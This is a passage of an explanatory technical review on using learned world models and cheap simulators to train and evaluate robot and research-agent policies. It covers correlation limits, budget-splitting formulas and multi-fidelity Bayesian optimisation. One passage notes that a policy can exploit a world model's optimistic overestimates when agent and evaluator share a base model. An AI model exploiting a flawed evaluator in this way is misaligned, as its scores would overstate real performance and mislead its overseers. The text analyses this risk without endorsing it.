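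These results probably overstate the gains. Each configuration had one training run, and Jin and colleagues report the highest success rate that any saved version of the policy reached on the evaluation episodes. On the bottle task, 12 of the 21 gains over the starting policy were under six points, so picking the best version could explain much of those 12 gains. Gains also appeared in a small trial on a physical robot, with ten attempts per policy. The starting policy averaged 10% progress through the stages of lifting a bottle, and two policies trained in video models averaged 25% and 30%.

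### Why the simulator's own test can't score the video

RoboTwin checks whether a task has succeeded using the simulation's state, such as the positions of objects. A generated video contains only pixels, so applying the same test would require estimating those positions from the images and showing that the estimates are accurate. Errors in the estimates would cause errors in the reward.

As Jin and colleagues point out, the simulator-trained policy therefore differs from the others in both the dynamics and the reward used to train it. Its 12-point lead over the best video-trained policy on the bell task could come from either. Rescoring the finished policy's RoboTwin runs with the learned reward can still separate errors in the reward from errors in the dynamics, but the reverse comparison would need the true reward for generated video.

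Yang and colleagues also tried their method on a robot task, using an ordinary simulator instead of generated video. A vision model estimated the policy's progress from eight frames of each run. Success rose from 37.4% to 41.2%, compared with 38.3% when the only reward was for whether the run succeeded. The learned reward gave the policy more to learn from, but every run still had to be simulated.

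### How well video models evaluate policies

A video model can also be used to test a finished policy. In *BWM*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the Boundless World Model, a video model that takes an initial image, the eight latest frames and 72 robot actions, and generates the next 72 frames. To evaluate a policy, they let it respond to the generated frames, then count how many of the resulting videos show success.

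The first comparison used five versions of π0.5, trained on between 10% and 100% of the available data. Their success rates in BWM had a Pearson correlation of 0.978 with those in RoboTwin. The correlation for Ctrl-World was slightly higher, at 0.986, and the weakest of the six video models reached 0.483. Five policies are too few for a precise estimate. If the data are normally distributed, the 95% interval for BWM runs from about 0.70 to almost 1. The policies were also widely spaced, as in *PrimeSim*, which makes them easier to rank.

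The second comparison used a physical robot. Tan and colleagues compared a single policy's predicted and real success rates on six tasks, with 25 attempts at each. A high correlation here shows that the video model can predict which tasks are hard for that policy, but it doesn't show that the model can rank policies.

| Evaluator | Average success (%) | Average error per task (points) | Correlation across tasks |
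|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robot | 50.7 | – | – |
| BWM, trained with failures | 58.7 | 14.7 | 0.91 |
| BWM, trained on successes only | 87.3 | 36.7 | 0.16 |
| Ctrl-World | 78.7 | 28.0 | 0.19 |

Most of the 14.7-point average error could be sampling noise. With 25 attempts on each side, even an evaluator with exactly the right success probabilities would show an average error of about 11 points.

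Including failures in the training data made BWM's predictions much more accurate. The robot succeeded in pushing a ball into a box 32% of the time. BWM predicted 96% when trained only on successes and 36% when trained with failures. Singh's rebuilt simulators of a walking robot had a similar problem because they were trained on a recording without falls. Ctrl-World's result dropped from 0.986 in the first comparison to 0.19 in the second, so a good result on one kind of evaluation may not carry over to another.

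### What a physics simulator offers that these models may not

When a physics simulator has the wrong friction, someone can usually measure the error and adjust for it. Language and video models also make semantic errors, meaning they get the events themselves wrong. A language model may predict that a broken program will run, or a video model may show a ball entering a box that it would have missed. In the robot comparison, for example, a model trained only on successes kept predicting success. Video models can make these errors even when their images look good. Tan and colleagues report benchmark results in which the commercial video generator Veo 3.1 scored 66 for image quality and 12 for the accuracy of the robot's path, while Ctrl-World scored 35 and 48. Part of that gap arises because Ctrl-World receives the robot's actions, whereas Veo is a general video generator.

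Resetting is also harder. A physics simulator can usually restart from exact positions and speeds, but a video model starts from images, and a bottle held firmly may look the same as one about to slip. Jin and colleagues say that their video models don't expose the hidden state of the environment, so a method that regularly copies the full state from one simulator to the other, as MFPG-PPO does, would need another way to transfer it. None of these experiments measured how much this would hurt training.

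Coupled rollouts have the same limit. A video model can start from the same image as the real robot, and the policy can use the same random numbers in both rollouts, but the noise inside the video model has no counterpart in the real world. The correlation between the two rollouts might still be high enough to be useful, but these studies didn't test it.

Pairing is much easier for research agents, because the world model and the sandbox can both score the same program. Yang and colleagues already collect such pairs, but use them only to fit the correction and set the weights. When the agent makes a single attempt, a control variate built from the same pairs would remove the scoring bias on average, even if the world model ranked solutions in the wrong order, but it could make the update noisier.

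Finally, an agent and its simulator may share a base model. A language model that writes a call to a function that doesn't exist may also predict that the call will work. Yang and colleagues use the same base model for both roles so that the agent can't simply be learning from a stronger model, but this makes shared errors more likely. They add to the risk by instructing the world model to assume that code works unless it can point to a definite fault. This avoids penalizing good programs, but it makes the world model's errors more likely to be overestimates, which a policy can exploit.

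Nobody has yet shown that shared blind spots caused harm in these experiments. The agents improved on real held-out tasks, so any such blind spots weren't severe enough to prevent learning. One could test this directly by replacing the world model with one of similar ability from another model family, then comparing how often each approves broken programs that the agent tends to write. In the robot experiments, the learned reward and the video models were trained on the same 3,000 trajectories, so they may be unreliable in the same unfamiliar situations.

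### Does a learned simulator remove the verification bottleneck?

*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) argues that an agent could get most of its feedback from learned stand-ins, which it calls world proxies, because real interaction is slow, sometimes irreversible and hard to run in parallel. These proxies include models that predict the next state, predict a program's output, retrieve past experience or judge a plan. Real results would keep updating both the proxy and the agent. The paper offers a framework rather than experiments, and it warns that a biased reward teaches biased behaviour and that a confidently wrong proxy can be worse than none.

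Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, argue that slow verification remains a fundamental limit. FIL stands for feedback information loop, the time between making a prediction and learning whether it was right. They estimate that methods which learn mainly from data have typically needed at least a million verified examples. Run in sequence, a million one-hour checks would take 114 years, and even a thousand one-day checks would take 2.7 years. They argue that world models don't remove this limit, because these models also need data from the slow environment and their predictions still differ from reality.

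They propose using human expertise to make each check more likely to succeed. If a random candidate succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in M checks is

$$P=1-(1-p)^M$$

With 20 checks, raising p from 1% to 10% raises the chance of at least one success from 18% to 88%. For GPU programs, their method searches first for code that compiles, then for code that gives correct results, and finally for code that runs fast. They report that this beat existing methods on a task where each check takes minutes. The experiment supports searching in stages, but their claim about world models rests on argument.

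The research-agent results are evidence against the strongest version of that claim. Rozanov and colleagues list machine-learning engineering among the slow tasks, with checks that take two minutes to an hour, and there a world model replaced about 90% of the real scoring with no apparent loss. The world model also needed no training on execution results. But it reduced real execution only by a constant factor. If a million hour-long checks become 100,000, then 100 machines could finish them in about six weeks. If each check takes a week, the same machines would need 19 years, and one machine would need almost four years just to collect the 200 score pairs for the first correction.

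A better world model might need a much smaller share of real runs, but none of these experiments shows that the share can shrink as checks get slower. Kaggle is also a favourable setting. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that many of these competitions and their winning solutions were published before current language models were trained, so the world model may have partly memorised what works. It could not have done so in a new area of chemistry, and BWM's results without failures suggest how optimistic a model's predictions can be about outcomes it has rarely seen.

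## When is expensive simulation worth its cost?

Yang and colleagues executed about 10% of their groups for real, but they didn't work out whether 10% was the best share. A formula gives the best share for a simpler task, estimating the average return of a fixed policy. That share depends on how much less a cheap run costs than an expensive one, and on how closely its return follows that of the expensive run coupled to it.

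### Splitting a budget between two simulators

In *Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation* (2016), Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger show how to divide a fixed budget among any number of simulators. They use control variates to combine the runs, so the estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the cheap simulators are.

With two simulators, let k be the cost of a cheap run divided by the cost of an expensive one, and let ρ be the correlation between the returns of coupled runs. A team that makes n expensive runs and m cheap ones spends the equivalent of n + km expensive runs. The variance of its estimate is σ²[(1−ρ²)/n + ρ²/m], where σ² is the variance of a single expensive return. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

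$$(n+km)\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{n}+\frac{\rho^2}{m}\right)\;\ge\;\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\sqrt{k\rho^2}\right)^2$$

and the best split makes the two sides equal. The right-hand side is the factor by which the variance changes, compared with spending the same budget on expensive runs alone. It is also the share of the budget that would give the same precision as before. Some worked values, which are illustrations rather than results from the paper:

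| Correlation ρ | Factor at k = 1/10 | Factor at k = 1/100 | Factor at k = 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 0.17 | above 1 | 1.005 | 0.97 |

The last column has the same cost ratio as the illustrative budget. Once the cheap simulator is this fast, making it faster hardly helps, but better agreement between the simulators would help much more.

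Cheap runs reduce the variance only if the factor is below 1. For a positive ρ, this means √(1−ρ²) < 1 − ρ√k. Squaring both sides and simplifying gives the break-even correlation:

$$\rho>\frac{2\sqrt{k}}{1+k}$$

This threshold is 0.02 at k = 1/10,000, 0.20 at 1/100, 0.57 at 1/10 and 0.94 at 1/2. Liu and colleagues measured two correlations on the robot arm, 0.17 step by step and 0.6 over whole episodes. At k = 1/100, these fall on opposite sides of the threshold and would lead to opposite decisions about the cheap simulator.

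The formula for the best split between cheap and expensive runs doesn't show whether cheap runs are worth using at all. Liu and colleagues warn that it can give more cheap runs than expensive ones even when expensive runs alone would be more precise. With their assumed cost ratio of 10 and a correlation of 0.5, it gives 1.8 cheap runs per expensive run, and the variance is about 5% higher than with expensive runs alone. Peherstorfer and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing every usable combination of simulators, including the expensive one alone.

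A faster substitute can be better than a more accurate one. Peherstorfer and colleagues used several simplified models to estimate how far a damaged plate bends. One had a correlation of 0.99999998 with the full model and ran 82 times faster, while another had a correlation of 0.99995 and ran about 1,400 times faster. Combining the full model with only the first would reduce the variance about 82-fold, compared with about 750-fold for only the second.

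Building either model took 1,000 runs of the full one, and the formula leaves this out. Suppose building a cheap simulator uses B expensive runs out of a total budget of p, and those runs serve no other purpose. With F as the factor from the table, building it pays only if

$$p>\frac{B}{1-F}$$

A surrogate that learns from 200 expensive runs, as in the call-centre study, is worth building only if the budget exceeds about 280 runs at F = 0.28 or 770 at F = 0.74. With a budget of 86 episodes, it isn't worth building one for a single estimate. If many policies will share the surrogate, p is the total budget for all of them, so building it is easier to justify.

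These calculations describe the noise in an estimate, not the quality of the final policy. Liu and colleagues say their optimal split holds for an idealised estimate, not for the algorithm they ran. Halving the noise may make little difference when the updates already point in a good direction, but reducing it mattered a great deal on the humanoid, where noisy updates made training collapse.

### Why an early correlation can mislead

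The correlation in the formula is for a particular policy, so it can change a lot during training even if neither simulator changes. Suppose each simulator's return is the sum of a shared part, which depends on the starting state and action noise that coupled runs have in common, and a part specific to that simulator. Early in training, a walking robot falls from some starting states and not others, so the shared part has a large variance, say 300. If the simulator-specific part has a variance of 100 in each simulator, the correlation is 300/400 = 0.75.

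Later the robot rarely falls, and the shared variance drops to 20. The variance of the specific part is still 100, so the correlation is now 20/120 = 0.17. At k = 1/100, the cheap runs used to cut the variance by almost half, and now they slightly increase it. The correlation also vanished in Badithela and colleagues' easy robot test, where almost every attempt succeeded.

During training, the policy also reaches new states, where the simulators may agree less. For example, an error in simulated friction hardly affects a robot that is standing still but can determine whether a running robot slips.

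Liu and colleagues therefore re-estimate the correlation as the policy changes, but a precise estimate takes many coupled runs. If 20 pairs give a correlation of 0.6, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.82. At k = 1/100, the benefit could then be anywhere from almost none to large. With all 86 expensive episodes, the interval would still be about 0.44 to 0.72.

In the robot arm experiment, which pooled four pairs from each of up to four updates, the method would apply the correction only if a constant correlation were at least 0.68. A constant correlation of 0.6 would leave the correction off, even though simulation was nearly free and the correction would have reduced the noise.

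Peherstorfer and colleagues are more optimistic about small pilot samples, because small errors in the correlation barely change the optimal number of runs of each model. But they used 100 pilot runs on the plate, where every correlation was above 0.997. That is so far from the break-even point that a small error couldn't have changed the decision to use the simplified models.

A different correlation matters when a team uses the cheap simulator to choose between policies. Here each data point is a policy's average return in the two simulators, and a high correlation over all policies can hide disagreement among the best ones:

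| Policy | Cheap return | Expensive return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 |
| B | 25 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 45 |
| D | 70 | 80 |
| E | 75 | 76 |
| F | 80 | 70 |

Over all six policies, the correlation is 0.97. Among D, E and F it is −0.99, so the cheap simulator ranks the three best policies in reverse order, though it is still useful for rejecting A, B and C. A team that measured the correlation early, when its policies resembled A, B and C, would have no warning that choosing F over D loses 10 points.

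### Cheap sources that make a search worse

The best evidence on harmful low-fidelity sources comes from multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation, which Ryou and colleagues used for drone flights. The method uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next design and the source to test it in.

*Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research* (Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues, 2024) compares multi-fidelity search, which uses both a cheap and an accurate source, with search that uses only the accurate one. The first tests used two standard functions. When the cheap source cost a tenth as much as the accurate one and was highly informative, multi-fidelity search saved up to 53% of the budget on one function and 33% on the other. When the cheap source cost half as much and was less informative, multi-fidelity search used about 7% and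 11% more budget than the accurate source alone.

They then searched three datasets of real materials and molecules. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the accurate results that a straight-line fit to the cheap results explains. The measured saving is the share of the budget saved in reaching 90% of the accurate-only search's improvement, using the better of two selection rules. The last column applies the budget formula to the same costs and R² values.

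| Task | Cost ratio | R² | Measured saving | Saving from the budget formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porous materials that separate xenon from krypton | 0.065 | 0.98 | 68% | 84% |
| Energy of dissolving a molecule | 0.1 | 0.88 | 59% | 59% |
| Polarizability of a molecule | 0.167 | 0.99 | 56% | 74% |
| Polarizability, with a worse cheap source | 0.5 | 0.49 | 7% | −46% |

In the last row, the cheap source was deliberately made less accurate and more expensive. One selection rule still saved 7%, but the other scored −100%, the value assigned when a search never reaches the target. The budget formula is for estimating an average, not for finding the best design, so the exact match in the second row is probably a coincidence. Still, the formula separates the three good sources from the bad one.

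Sabanza-Gil and colleagues suggest using a cheap source if it costs less than a tenth as much as the accurate one and has an R² above 0.8. This rule is cautious, since the cheap source in the polarizability task exceeded the cost limit and using it still saved more than half the budget. The review *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) gives no cut-offs and requires only that the cheap source provide enough information about the accurate result relative to its cost.

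The R² in this rule has the same weakness as the correlation over all six policies. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues calculated it from 100 designs drawn evenly from the whole range, so few would be among the best. On the test functions, the multi-fidelity search lost its advantage when the target was the best result the accurate-only search had found. Poor agreement among the best designs would explain this, but they didn't test that.

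A source with no useful information can do more damage. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2022) searched for the maximum of a test function with six inputs. The cheap source was a biased copy of the function in one version of the experiment and an unrelated function in the other. Each cost a fifth as much as the accurate source, and the researchers repeated each search 100 times.

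The multi-fidelity search found good solutions faster than the accurate-only search when the cheap source was a biased copy of the accurate one, but it never caught up when the cheap source was an unrelated function. Mikkola and colleagues suspect that it used too much of its budget learning that the two sources were unrelated. Making each query to the unrelated function use more of the budget didn't reliably keep the search from choosing it. When a cheap query used 80% as much budget as an accurate one, one selection rule still devoted 82% of its budget to cheap queries, and another devoted 42%.

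The statistical model's starting assumptions seem to be part of the problem. The model has a setting for how closely the cheap source resembles the accurate one, and the search failed when the researchers set it too high for an unrelated source. The model also appears able to represent only positive relationships, which may be why a cheap source with its sign reversed slowed some searches. In contrast, the control variate in Liu and colleagues' hopper experiment could exploit a reversed reward.

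Mikkola and colleagues propose a safeguard that works with any search of this kind. At each round, it finds the design that an accurate-only search would test next. It allows the multi-fidelity search to choose the query only under two conditions:

- The statistical model can already predict the accurate result for that design with little uncertainty.
- The query that the multi-fidelity search wants to make offers enough information for its cost.

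Otherwise it tests the design in the accurate source. With the unrelated function, the protected search stayed close to the accurate-only one. But in a test that tuned a prediction program, where the cheap source was excellent, the protected search fell behind the unprotected one under one of the two selection rules. The researchers also prove a "no harm" guarantee, which limits how much worse the protected search can do than an accurate-only search with one fewer accurate query. The limit grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so they consider it useful only in the first few.

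These experiments search over fixed designs with few inputs, whereas a neural-network policy has thousands of weights. The closest result in reinforcement learning is from Liu and colleagues' experiment with a running cheetah, where the cheap data was also harmful.

### What makes a check informative

A control variate or a search uses expensive runs continually, but a check uses them in a batch, and the team has to decide whether that batch is worth running. The check is informative only if it tests the current policy, can change a decision, includes enough independent runs, and uses a reference that is closer to the real target than the cheap simulator is.

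Checking an earlier version of a policy can give false reassurance. A team that checked the language model in *Better Call Reward* only at step 15 would have missed its decline by step 45. Policies also often need random variation in their actions to learn, but not to perform. Liu and colleagues trained their robot arm with this variation and switched it off for the final test. A team that tests a policy with the variation on but deploys it with the variation off hasn't tested the policy it is deploying.

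Even a perfectly accurate check is worthless if the team would do the same thing whatever the result. Suppose a team prefers policy A to policy B and believes that A is better by d points, with a normally distributed uncertainty of s points. If a check revealed the exact difference, the team could switch whenever B turned out to be better. The average gain from being able to switch is

$$s\left[\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{d}{s}\right)-\tfrac{d}{s}\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d}{s}\right)\right)\right]$$

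where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability.

| Expected lead of A | Uncertainty | Average gain from a perfect check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 5 points | less than 0.0001 points |
| 2 points | 5 points | 1.2 points |
| 2 points | 20 points | 7.0 points |

A real check is noisy, so it is worth less than the gain in the last column. If the computing time costs more than even that, the team should skip the check and keep A. A check is most valuable when the candidates look similar and the team knows little about how the cheap simulator's errors affect them. It has no value if the team will release A whatever the result.

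Sifaou and Simeone's rule for choosing a simulator follows similar logic, because it measures how much a batch would reveal about which candidate policy is best. They trained three candidates. Once one of them has a 98% probability of being the best, a further batch can reveal at most about a tenth as much as when all three are equally likely. The rule then tends to choose the most accurate simulator. Those runs can still improve the policies as training data, but they help little in choosing among them.

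The number of runs can also be misleading, because runs that share a cause aren't independent. Suppose a wind-farm team runs 80 episodes, 20 in each of four wind conditions, and half of the variance in returns comes from the wind condition. The precision is then the same as from

$$\frac{80}{1+(20-1)\times 0.5}\approx 7.6$$

independent episodes. If the policy fails in a fifth wind condition, running more episodes in the same four won't reveal it. Ten episodes in each of eight conditions would use the same computing time and be worth about 15 independent ones. Steps within an episode have the same problem, as with the robot arm's 240 pairs of steps from only four episodes.

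A simulator that uses more computing time isn't necessarily closer to reality. Suppose a policy's return is 78 in the cheap simulator, 80 in the expensive one and 50 in the real system, because both simulators leave out the same gusts of wind. A check that compares the two simulators would pass, with a gap of only 2 points, even though the expensive one overestimates the real return by 30. This is most likely when the cheap simulator was trained on the expensive one's output, since it will then have copied the omission.

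The expensive simulator can be less accurate than the cheap one. If engineers had fitted the cheap simulator to measurements from the real system, it might give 55 while the expensive one, which is finer but uncalibrated, gave 80. Correcting the cheap simulator to match the expensive one would then make it less accurate. For their guarantee, Sifaou and Simeone assume that the most accurate simulator is identical to the true environment, which excludes this case.

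In Sabanza-Gil and colleagues' results, what a saving means depends on which source was treated as accurate. For dissolving energy and polarizability, that source was a laboratory measurement, so the search found molecules with good measured values. For the porous materials, it was a simulation that takes 230 minutes per material, so the 68% saving is in finding the material with the best simulated performance. Laboratory tests would still be needed to show whether that material separates the gases well in practice.
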